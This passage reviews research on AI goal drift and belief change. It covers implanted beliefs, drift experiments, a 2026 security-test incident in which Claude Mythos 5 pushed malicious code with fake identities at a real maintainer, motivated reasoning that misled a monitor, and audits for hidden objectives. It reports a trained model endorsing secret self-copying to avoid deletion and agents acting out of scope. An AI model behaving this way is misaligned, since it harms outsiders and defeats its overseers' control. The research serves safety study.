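Training can also give a model a belief. In a small 2026 experiment, a researcher fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-32B on 6,903 invented documents that all supported one fictional claim, that in 2027 a research consortium assesses the leading long-running AI agents and concludes that most are moral persons. The researcher then looked for changes in how the model answered questions about values.

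Fifty questions concerned an AI that had taken money from its user's bitcoin wallet as payment for degrading work. The original model almost never sided with the AI, while the trained model did so in 38% of its answers. The original model sided with the AI even more often than the trained one when its prompt included a summary of the fictional fact. In longer interviews about AI welfare, the trained model called itself a moral person and, in one interview, endorsed secretly copying itself to another server to avoid deletion. It still behaved much like the original model in five workplace scenarios, including one where another AI complained of unpaid work and the model could send it money without permission.

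The model's goal may have shifted, so that it came to value AIs for themselves, or it may have always valued moral persons and now believed that some AIs were among them. The researcher raises this question but leaves it open. The experiment couldn't have answered it, because "AIs are moral persons" is partly a moral judgment. The fictional report also contained empirical findings, for example that the agents recognised past commitments as their own. Training one copy of the model on these findings and another on the moral judgment would have told us more.

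The workplace results are some evidence against a new terminal goal, because such a goal should affect the model's behaviour whenever an AI's interests are at stake. But the trained model often seemed to need a cue, such as the year 2027, before it mentioned the fact. A belief that the model fails to recall would also leave its behaviour unchanged.

### Goal drift under pressure

Goal-drift experiments give an agent a goal and measure how far its actions depart from that goal. The goal is usually in the system prompt, the standing instructions that an agent receives first. In 2025, Rauno Arike and colleagues built a simulation in which an agent manages an investment fund and is told either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions. Stocks that serve one goal work against the other. As it invests, the agent receives messages that push it toward the other goal. For instance, a pension trustee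 writes that the fund's returns are 4.5% below the required level and demands "performance, not principles". Once the agent has invested its whole budget, its drift score is the share of the money in stocks that work against its assigned goal, from 0 to 1.

*Inherited Goal Drift* repeated this with newer models. Over 30 steps of pressure, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini stayed at or near zero drift. The newer models then took over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted, with its whole transcript in their context. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift, although neither had drifted when starting afresh. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

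In the goal-reversal test, an agent pursued profit for 15 steps. The researchers then rewrote its system prompt to make low emissions the goal, without announcing the change, and observed the agent for ten more steps. GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning usually switched. Hardly any agents mixed the two goals.

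The same six researchers also tested programming agents in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026). They gave each agent 12 tasks and a rule that favoured one value over another, such as efficiency over security. In half of the conditions, comments in the code argued against the rule. They then swapped the two values and ran everything again, with ten runs per condition. Under pressure to break an efficiency rule for the sake of security, GPT-5 mini was breaking the rule every time by the ninth task. It showed no comparable drift when the values were reversed. Grok Code Fast 1 was an exception to the general pattern, because comments persuaded it to export personal data that its rule required it to anonymise.

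Saebo and colleagues conclude that agents abandon rules that conflict with strongly held values. This is plausible, but it would mean that the agents' values stayed the same. If GPT-5 mini cared more about security than about the rule from the start, the comments only prompted it to act on that preference. It drifted from an assigned goal that may never have been its own.

Drift also seems rare in ordinary long jobs with current models. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) had agents build browser games over about a thousand model calls each, and judged whether their work still served the task. No configuration drifted. On large games, the share of gpt-6.1-sol's work that followed its initial plan fell from 100% to 91.4% in the last quarter of the run, but all of its work still served the goal. Most of the unplanned work was on features approved after the agent wrote the plan, so a score based on departures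 from the plan would have wrongly counted adaptation as drift.

### What the drift scores leave open

*Inherited Goal Drift* offers two explanations for why the Claude agent kept buying profitable stocks after its prompt had changed: the agent didn't realise that the prompt was different, or it chose to disregard the new goal because of what had happened earlier. A third possibility is that the agent saw both goals, one in the prompt and one reflected in 15 steps of its own work, and wrongly concluded that the older one still applied.

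Which of these behaviors counts as a goal shift depends on the goal one attributes to the agent at the start, but the drift score is the same either way. If the terminal goal was profit, an agent that keeps buying profitable stocks has kept its goal, and the agents that switched have changed theirs. If the goal was to do what the operator wants, the agents that switched kept it, and the one that kept buying either missed the instruction or misjudged it.

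Some of the evidence suggests that models fail to notice an instruction. Extended reasoning helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 to switch, and reasoning seems more likely to help a model find an instruction than to give it a different terminal goal. An agent can also break an instruction without any change in its values because the instruction is no longer in its context. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes how these agents compress their context to save space, which can silently erase safety constraints set at the start of a run. In a small experiment in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026), removing an agent's external record of its plan was enough to make it abandon the plan.

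Other results suggest that the model misunderstood the instruction. Under the original prompt, GPT-5-mini invested new money correctly but didn't always sell the stocks it had inherited. Its drift disappeared when the researchers stated explicitly that the whole budget, including current holdings, had to serve the goal. The explicit prompt worked less well for other models, and some that took over after a long phase of buying low-emission stocks still kept those stocks.

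Beliefs about authority could matter too. When the system prompt asked for profit and a user message asked for low emissions, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, while the Gemini models usually followed the user. But the Gemini models had switched goals promptly when the system prompt changed, so they may have believed that the latest instruction was the valid one. *Inherited Goal Drift* found little correlation overall between obeying the system prompt in this test and resisting drift, so a mistaken view of authority can't explain all of the drift.

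The pressure messages make these accounts harder to tell apart. One comment that Saebo and colleagues used against a rule to export raw user records claims that outside auditors have found personal data in the output and rated this critical, predicts heavy fines, and then orders, effective immediately, that everything be anonymised. An agent that complies may have updated its estimate of the legal risk, given privacy more weight, or concluded that the company had changed its rule.

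Saebo and colleagues separated intentional violations from incompetence by using a second model to look for signs that the agent had planned them. In one condition without pressure, an automatic check found growing numbers of violations, but the second model found no signs of planning, so these were probably mistakes. Signs of planning don't distinguish a new belief from a new goal, though, because both would lead to deliberate violations. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), testers still lack a general criterion for goal drift, and the proposed measures are early and unstandardised.

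### An experiment that could separate the accounts

A better experiment would vary the parts of the message independently. For the agent that ships medicine, the factual part could be "30 of the last 100 batches from this line were contaminated". The evaluative part could be "harm to one patient should count for far more than a cure for another". The instruction could be "quality control wants every batch held". Each part is either present or replaced by neutral text of the same length, which gives eight messages. The experimenter would show each message to many fresh copies of the agent and divide the copies among four tasks:

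1. Some decide what to do with their own batch.
2. Others state, in a separate session, how likely contamination is.
3. Others state whose instructions currently apply and what those instructions are.
4. The rest make a choice with all the relevant facts stipulated. The batch comes from a set in which exactly 12% are contaminated, the ward has other stock, and the operator has confirmed that the agent may decide for itself.

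The fourth task works because the original agent ships at a known risk of 12%, while the agent with the shifted goal holds. Comparing each group with the copies that read only neutral text gives these readings:

| What the message changes | What probably moved |
| --- | --- |
| The stated chance of contamination and the choice about the agent's own batch | A belief about the batch |
| The answer about instructions and the choice about its own batch | A belief about which instruction holds |
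| The choice at a known 12% | The goal, or the attitude to risk |
| Only the choice about its own batch | The planner, or a belief that nobody asked about |

The design tests whether facts affect only beliefs and appeals to values affect only goals. If the purely factual message makes copies of the agent hold a batch when the chance of contamination is known to be 12%, the facts have changed the agent's goal or its attitude to risk. If the evaluative message raises the agent's stated chance of contamination, the agent's values have affected its estimate.

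This takes more runs than the drift experiments used. With ten runs per condition, a proportion near one half has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so only very large effects are detectable. A hundred runs per condition would reduce the standard error to 5 points, but testing eight messages on four tasks would then require 3,200 runs.

The same steps would help with the goal-reversal test. The experimenter could ask one copy of the Claude agent to state its current instructions and let another continue to trade. If the first correctly named low emissions as the goal and the second still bought for profit, the agent hadn't just overlooked the new prompt. The experimenter could then tell a third copy that the operator had changed the goal at step 15 and meant the new goal to apply from then on. If that copy also kept buying for profit, a mistaken belief about the instruction would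 be a poor explanation.

### Studies that come close

Several recent studies use parts of this design. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) sorts real persuasive replies by type of claim and strategy, and asks eight models whether each reply would change the original poster's view. Because the replies weren't written for the study, the factual and evaluative ones may also differ in topic, length and quality. In *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025) wrote beliefs into agents' prompts, each with a strength from 1 to 5. They used both knowledge questions and ethical cases, but to study open-mindedness and group pressure, not to compare the two kinds of content. Their "beliefs" about the ethical cases are verdicts on questions such as whether an insurance seller acted in bad faith.

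*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) studies persuaders, but it uses a game that specifies the target's knowledge and values separately. The target chooses among three policy proposals and lacks four of the nine facts about their effects. In the first experiment, the target is a simple program with fixed values, so only information can change its choice. OpenAI's model o3 did no better than chance against this program when o3 had to discover the program's knowledge and values itself. With human targets, o3 outperformed human persuaders, which Moore and colleagues think may be due to rhetoric. A language model could replace the program as the target, with the same assigned values and the same disclosures. If the model changed its choice when the program didn't, the information alone wouldn't explain the change.

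When beliefs are measured separately, a model's stated probability may be unrelated to its decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* without assuming anything about the models' values. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a disease and, in a separate session, for a diagnosis. If the stated probability reflected all the information the model had about the patient, the diagnosis wouldn't help predict who was ill once the probability was known. It did help, so the models had information that their stated probabilities left out, but the discrepancy was small for the strongest models.

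A model could pass this test without stating its real probabilities. For example, it would pass if it believed 10% but always reported 30%, and distorted all its other estimates in the same systematic way. The test also assumes that the model's utilities don't depend on what it has read, but a goal-shifting message would change them. An experimenter would therefore have to run the test separately for each message, varying only the patients.

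*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) compares models' estimates of their own chance of success with their decisions to accept or decline contracts, and infers a utility function that describes how risk-averse each model is. It doesn't test whether a message changes a model's estimates or its risk aversion.

The closest study so far, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), does test this. Yamin, Tang and colleagues again asked models for probabilities and diagnoses in separate sessions, but this time the models could defer the decision. From the choices, they inferred how much weight each model gave to avoiding a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral. They then gave the models either a prompt stating the weights to use, to target the model's goal, or one stating the true probability of illness, to target its belief.

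For each prompt, they calculated how much the model's decisions should improve if only the targeted part changed, and compared this with the actual improvement. For the prompts about costs, the correlation was 0.56, rising to 0.91 when they used the costs the model seemed to have adopted instead of the ones they had asked for. For the prompts about probability, the correlation was −0.26 with costs held fixed and 0.75 with costs allowed to change. Supplying a fact seemed to have changed the model's preferences, making it less willing to defer.

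The two higher figures are weaker evidence than they look, because Yamin and colleagues inferred the new costs from the same decisions they then tried to predict, and a goal that is allowed to change after a message can fit many different decisions. The −0.26 doesn't have this problem. It means that a new probability combined with the old costs does not account for what the models did.

Another comparison by Yamin and colleagues, in which the question included the model's own earlier estimate, suggests why. The estimate added nothing the model hadn't already reported, but including it also changed the inferred costs. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort made the choice implied by its estimates and inferred costs in 74.6% of cases without its estimate in the prompt, and in all cases with the estimate included and the costs inferred again. The simplest explanation is that the model didn't consistently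 rely on its estimate until the number appeared in the prompt, in which case the change was in the planner. The eight-message experiment therefore also needs a control message that only repeats the agent's own estimate.

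## A security incident examined: false belief or wrong goal

In July 2026, an AI agent attacked a real person during a security test, often reasoning that the person was simulated. Investigators later restarted the agent from a saved point and gave it different facts, much as an auditor would compare copies of the factory agent.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was testing models on a capture-the-flag challenge, in which an agent breaks into a simulated network to find a hidden piece of data, the flag. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, and it deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's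 GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. People caught the code in time, and the institute has found no evidence of real-world harm. Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas". In August, the institute could not yet tell how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

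### Two explanations

Mythos 5 may have held a false belief. On this account, it cared about not harming outsiders but took the maintainer for a character planted by the designers of the exercise. Suppose the model values the progress from an attack at 10 and the harm to a real maintainer at −200. If it assigns probability *p* to the maintainer being real, the expected value of attacking is 10 − 200*p*, so it attacks only when *p* is below 5%. A model that expects everyone in an exercise to be simulated might put *p* at 1% and attack.

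Alternatively, the model may have been disposed to finish the task and adopted whatever belief permitted it. In that case, the evidence no longer determines *p*. When an attack looks like the only way to the flag, the model settles on a value of *p* below 5%, and new evidence may not change it. The fault is then in the planner, but it can have the same effect as a goal that gives outsiders little weight. If the goal gave the harm a weight below 10 instead of 200, the model would attack even if it were certain that the maintainer was real.

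The test conditions fit both explanations. In some runs, misconfigured instructions led the agent to believe, wrongly, that no permitted solution existed. If the agent assumed every exercise was solvable, it had some reason to think an odd-looking route was the intended one. But it was also under the most pressure to find an excuse for going out of bounds. UK AISI adds that in other runs the agent went out of bounds even though it had the instructions it needed.

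### Telling the model that the target was real

When a long task fills a model's context, the model can continue from a summary of its work. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, took the summary from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, that it was outside the authorised targets, and that an attack would affect real people. The model then continued for up to 50 turns, with a simulator in place of the internet. The researchers ran it 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to all 16.

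In every run, Mythos 5 continued the attack or at least prepared to continue it, even with all 16. If it had accepted them, *p* would have been close to 1 and attacking would have been worth about −190, so a model that was only mistaken would have stopped.

However, a model may not believe what it is told. The edited summary contradicted itself by still listing steps of the attack among the things to do next. A model might also start out very sure that everyone in an exercise is simulated. If it is 99% sure, and then sees evidence that is 20 times as likely with a real person as with a simulated one, it should still be 83% sure. But that leaves a 17% chance that the maintainer is real, which gives attacking an expected value of about −24. A model that cared this much about outsiders would only have to take the clarifications somewhat seriously to decide against attacking.

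According to one clarification, nothing in the exercise used the project's software, so the attack would not reach the flag. A model that believed the whole summary would have had no reason to attack, even if its only goal was to get the flag. The 25 runs therefore can't show that Mythos 5 knowingly harmed a real person in order to win. Either it doubted the clarifications or it followed the plan in its notes without weighing the clarifications. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), a news account of the investigations, gives the second possibility some support. It reports that attacks almost never stopped once they had begun, and Järviniemi and colleagues restarted the model in the middle of one.

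In a further test, Järviniemi and colleagues kept the 16 clarifications and added a section, headed as a scope correction, that ordered the model not to attack the maintainers and to undo anything already done to them. Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 runs. They find even three concerning, although they note that such limits would usually come in the system prompt or from the user. The 22 runs in which it stopped are more useful for telling goals from beliefs. The summary had already described the maintainers as real and out of scope, so the new section mainly added emphasis and an explicit order. A model determined to finish the task at any cost would have ignored the order too. Mythos 5 seems to have given much more weight to a prohibition than to facts about who would be harmed.

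### What it said when asked

The researchers also gave the edited summaries to copies of the model and asked them about the attack instead of letting them continue. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its rate of attack stayed the same.

Five of the six other models in this comparison (Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't attack. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

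These answers don't establish that the models knew what they were doing when they acted, or that their goals were at fault. The copy that answered had just been asked the question, but the copy that acted may never have considered it. Depending on the model, only 11–57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the diagnosis experiments described earlier, GPT-5 seemed not to rely consistently on its own probability estimate until the number appeared in its prompt. Mythos 5 may likewise be able to produce the right belief when asked but not use it when it acts.

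This would be carelessness rather than ignorance. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend, may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. They could not check this without details of how Anthropic trained the model. Leaving the model's answer in its context and letting it continue could help narrow down the explanations. If it stopped, it would be more likely that the model had earlier failed to use what it believed. If it wrote that the attack would harm a real person and still attacked, failure to consult that belief would no longer explain the attack.

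### Reasons that all pointed one way

When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for answering no. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of justification that they considered clearly invalid. In the most common, the model cited a file in the project containing instructions for an AI coding assistant and concluded that the maintainer was a planted AI agent, though many human programmers keep such a file. Other justifications were circular. For example, Mythos 5 argued that responsible designers would never make an exercise depend on attacking a stranger, so the maintainer must belong to the exercise. This assumes that the attack was part of the exercise, which was the point in question.

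Every model in the comparison gave some invalid justifications, but Mythos 5 gave the most. Less capable Claude models gave fewer, so lack of ability is a poor explanation. The invalid justifications also all supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as evidence of "motivated reasoning", probably directed at completing the assigned task.

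The one-sidedness of the errors is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that sincerely believed the maintainer was not real would also have made errors that leaned one way. The maintainer was real, so anyone arguing otherwise would probably have needed bad arguments, whatever their motives.

The change in the answers over time is harder to explain away. In the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, the researchers questioned Mythos 5 after every turn. The longer it had been attacking, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated and that the attack would help with the task, and the more invalid justifications it gave. Another model, Opus 5, judged whether the results Mythos 5 had seen in each run supported a link between the maintainer and the exercise. It found evidence against a link in 18 runs, no evidence either way in six, and evidence for a link in one. Mythos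 5's answers were therefore moving away from the evidence. The simulator itself could have given Mythos 5 a reason to suspect that nothing was real, but only 9% of runs included reasoning about whether the tool results were simulated.

A reversed version of the test would be more decisive. Its instructions would say that simulated accounts are decoys and that attacking one ends the run in failure. The evidence about the maintainer would stay the same, but believing the maintainer was simulated would no longer help the model finish. If Mythos 5 still took the maintainer for a simulation, it would probably have a fixed, mistaken expectation about exercises. If it now found reasons to think the maintainer was real, the task would be shaping its beliefs.

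### Anthropic's reading

Anthropic had already changed its mind about similar cases. In July, it disclosed three incidents from its own security evaluations, in which the models had been told they had no internet access but a misconfiguration had left it open. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public repository of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic reported in July that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, it withdrew that explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models said they believed.

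Anthropic now attributes such behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. In the sum 10 − 200*p*, biased reasoning lowers *p* and recklessness lowers the 200. To look for bias, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, without the rest of the task. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. This is a stronger test than a comparison between models because the model and each piece of evidence were the same. However, the copies did not see the task's false statement that there was no internet access, so some of the difference may have been reasonable.

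Some evidence suggests recklessness. Mythos 5 noted several times in its reasoning that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated. Making it clearer that the environment was real led the model to acknowledge more risk of harm but didn't meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence that the environment was real became unambiguous, though stopping at all is some evidence that it gave weight to outsiders.

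Another of these incidents, involving Claude Opus 4.7, was closer to a case of plain false belief. The model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the model's behaviour in the UK AISI incident "a severe form of dishonesty". This fits poorly with a sincere mistake, since lying to someone the model took for a fictional character would hardly be dishonest. The institute and Anthropic agree that the model's reasoning leaned towards whatever allowed it to continue, but they have different evidence about the origin of this bias. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured models that reach conclusions useful for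 finishing a task, whether or not the evidence supports them, and admit that their own evidence is indirect. Anthropic found cases of biased reasoning in its training records, but they did not become more frequent as training went on. It takes this as a sign that the training did not directly encourage the bias, and it found no single root cause.

The bias is a practical problem for anyone who monitors agents by reading their reasoning. Anthropic tested such a monitor on its own Mythos 5 incident. The monitor missed the incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

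### Fewer attacks by newer models

Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated security challenges to measure how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. When a model didn't complete an attack, they also recorded the main reason found in its reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason when it didn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
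| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

A low rate of attempted attacks isn't always evidence of good goals. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver an attack, mostly because it expected to fail. The three Claude models released after Mythos 5 look better because they usually gave scope or harm as their reason for holding back. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that improved alignment training may have contributed to this, but the institute can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised a test.

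Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended, in only 2% of runs. The newer Claude models suspected this much more often. A model that suspects it is being evaluated will refrain from attacking whether its goal is to protect outsiders or to pass the test. Without that suspicion, it will refrain only if its goal is to protect outsiders.

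For suspicion alone to explain Mythos 5.1's 0.3% attack rate, the model would have to suspect a test in 99.5% of runs. This assumes it had the same disposition as Mythos 5, attacking in 60% of the runs in which it suspected nothing and in none of the others. That much suspicion is possible, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down. But if Mythos 5.1 suspected nothing in even a tenth of the runs, the same disposition would produce an attack rate of 6%, so something besides suspicion must have improved to bring the rate down to 0.3%.

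A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack because it expects to harm nobody. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Its 32% attack rate may therefore overstate what it would do to real people, although the attacks were still outside the scope it had been given. Anthropic's own replication of the package incident has the same problem. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, always after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count such behaviour as evidence of misalignment anyway, partly because models sometimes say they are in a simulation when their work is real.

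A measurement of how much the suspicion changes behaviour is missing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes this criticism of Anthropic's report on the newer Mythos 5.2. Using methods that read a model's internal states, Anthropic found that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of that model's audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. An evaluator could estimate this by running a scenario with and without the details that reveal it is a test, while keeping the target, scope and likely harm the same.

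## Evidence from inside the model

Behavioural tests can only infer an agent's goals and beliefs from what it does or writes. Someone with access to the model can also examine the computation that produces that behaviour. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through dozens of layers. Each layer computes new activations from the previous ones using the model's weights, which are numbers learned in training. A persuasive message doesn't change the weights, so any shift it causes must appear in the activations. If the factory agent computed the chance of contamination and the value of each outcome in different parts of the model, an auditor could check which of the two had changed.

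The weights determine everything the agent would do, but so does its complete policy, and knowing that policy wasn't enough to identify the agent's goal. Weights and activations also show how the agent computes its choices, but this helps only if the auditor can work out what the numbers represent.

### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some fact from activations. To build one for contamination, the auditor would run the agent on thousands of batches of known status, record the activations, and train the classifier to tell clean from contaminated. If the probe also works on new batches, the activations contain information about contamination, but the agent may not use that information. The probe may also have learned to detect something that merely accompanies contamination, such as longer laboratory reports.

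The auditor has to intervene to find out what the agent uses. Activation patching overwrites some activations with those from a different input. Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to them. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes a common way to find a direction, which is to average the activations over each of two contrasting sets of texts and subtract one average from the other. Levine gives the example that in several chat models, a single direction can be used both to predict whether the model will refuse a request and to turn refusal on or off.

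Two experiments with OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B were less successful. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the model navigate grids drawn in text. They trained a probe to recover the model's internal map of its own position, the goal and the walls, and the probe labelled around 70% of squares correctly. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. They conclude that many failures came from a poor internal map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The example of the drone with the bad map requires the same distinction.

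That figure probably overstates how well the decoded map explains the model's wrong moves, because some of them will fit a blurred map by chance. The share was 88% in nearly open grids, where several moves are often equally good, and 37% in mazes, where only one is, a pattern that chance agreement would also produce. The model's moves fitted the real grid better than the decoded one, at about 87% against 82.5%. When Arghal and colleagues patched in activations from a grid with the agent or the goal on another square, the model's choices changed only if they patched every layer at once.

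Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, gave the same model a grid with a key and a locked door. A probe on the activations from the latest stretch of its reasoning measured fairly well how settled the model was on a move. Steering those activations toward a chosen move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering in a random direction of the same size. Copying in the activations for the whole stretch from another run worked in 20.8%. Adding one sentence to the model's half-finished reasoning, asserting that its second choice was correct, had a far larger effect. The model switched every time if the move it would otherwise have made had a probability below 70%, and 62.5% of the time even if that probability was 95% or more.

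They caution that these failures don't prove that the model doesn't use the information, since other edits might have worked. An auditor can therefore learn a good deal about what a part of the network does from a successful edit, but very little from a failed one. A model can also have information and not use it. In three cases that Okcu and colleagues describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and went that way anyway.

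### How deeply a model holds an implanted fact

Beliefs are easier to study when researchers have put them in the model themselves. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in the open model Llama 3.3 70B. The facts ranged from plausible news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For each fact, a language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook chapters, as if the fact were true. The researchers trained Llama on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. For comparison, they also tried stating the fact in a persuasive system prompt and editing the model's weights directly.

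They then tested each belief in three ways. First, they gave the model tasks that depended on the belief without mentioning it. For example, a model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Second, they challenged the belief, either by telling the model that its training had included something false or by having a second model argue against the belief for four turns. Third, they used probes.

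The document-trained models applied all but the most absurd facts in these indirect tasks, and mostly kept to them under pressure. Prompted models applied the facts too, but often gave them up when challenged. Direct editing didn't produce beliefs that carried over to other tasks.

The researchers' probes, trained on ordinary true and false statements, classed most of the implanted facts as true whether they came from prompts or documents. This limits the use of such probes for auditing persuasion, because a persuasive message reaches the agent the way a prompt does. Even if a probe showed that the factory agent now represents its batch as contaminated, the agent might still drop the idea at the first objection.

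Some prompted beliefs are less fragile. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) told Google's Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to persuade otherwise. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen didn't have that effect. They suspect that plausibility matters, as it did in Slocum and colleagues' work.

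A stricter probe did separate most of the false facts from true ones. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and looked for any direction in its activations that separated true from false, including on subjects the probe hadn't seen. Among the most plausible false facts, the probe missed all the invented events from after the model's training data ended and three of the five from before. The model may still have believed the false facts the probe detected. The invented documents contained more words of surprise than normal web text, and the probe may have relied on traces of that.

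The model that learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Smith and colleagues conclude that nobody can assume training has implanted a belief. Checking whether it has is the same problem as checking any other belief.

### Representations of value

Researchers have looked for goals with the same tools. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between pairs of tasks, and used the choices to estimate a utility for each task. It then trained a probe to predict these utilities from the activations at the end of the task description, using 4,000 tasks for training and another 1,000 for testing. The paper concludes that the probe's direction meets its three criteria for being evaluative: it predicts preferences in new contexts, changes when the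 model's evaluation of a task changes, and alters the model's choices when used for steering.

It also reports that the sign of the direction's reading flips when the model takes on an evil persona. If the direction represents the model's goal, a prompt can reverse that goal without changing the weights. But the direction may instead represent what the current character would prefer. That would be closer to a belief about the character, and the model's goal would be to play the part.

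Work on named values has a similar ambiguity. *BACH-V* (2026) trains a probe to detect a value, then adds the probe's direction while the model repeatedly answers the same choice questions, and measures how the answers shift. *Steering Geometry* (2026) compares directions averaged from contrasting answers with directions optimised to push answers toward a value, and checks both against the model's own representation of that value. This check matters because a direction can change answers even if the model does not normally use it.

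Suppose steering with a direction labelled "caution" makes the factory agent hold its batch. The steering may have made the agent care more about patients, or raised its estimate of contamination. The second is plausible, since *Belief Dynamics* models steering as a change in what the model believes. The auditor could ask the steered agent to predict how many of the next 100 batches will fail a laboratory test. If the answer rises from 10 to 30, the steering has changed the agent's beliefs, whether or not it also changed its values.

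Some components may combine belief and value in one number. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for neurons that track the value of a partly written answer, which is the reward the model can expect if it continues. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so this expected reward is also the probability of being right. In the factory agent, the corresponding number would be the score of shipping. It falls from +5 to −5 after either the belief shift or the goal shift, so an auditor who saw it fall could not tell which shift had caused it.

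### Auditing models with hidden objectives

An auditor may not know what to look for. Researchers study this problem with audit games, in which they train a model to have a hidden objective and challenge others to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an early game in which three of four human teams discovered that a model was secretly exploiting flaws in how its answers would be scored. The paper's own benchmark uses an AI investigator instead of human teams and has 56 target models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests or trying to make users emotionally attached.

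The targets are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional model called PRISM-4. Half learned their behaviour from sample conversations and half from 40,000 documents reporting that evaluators had observed it in PRISM-4. All were then trained not to confess. The investigator, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each target 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses each time.

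| Tools | Hidden behaviour found |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many automatically written texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

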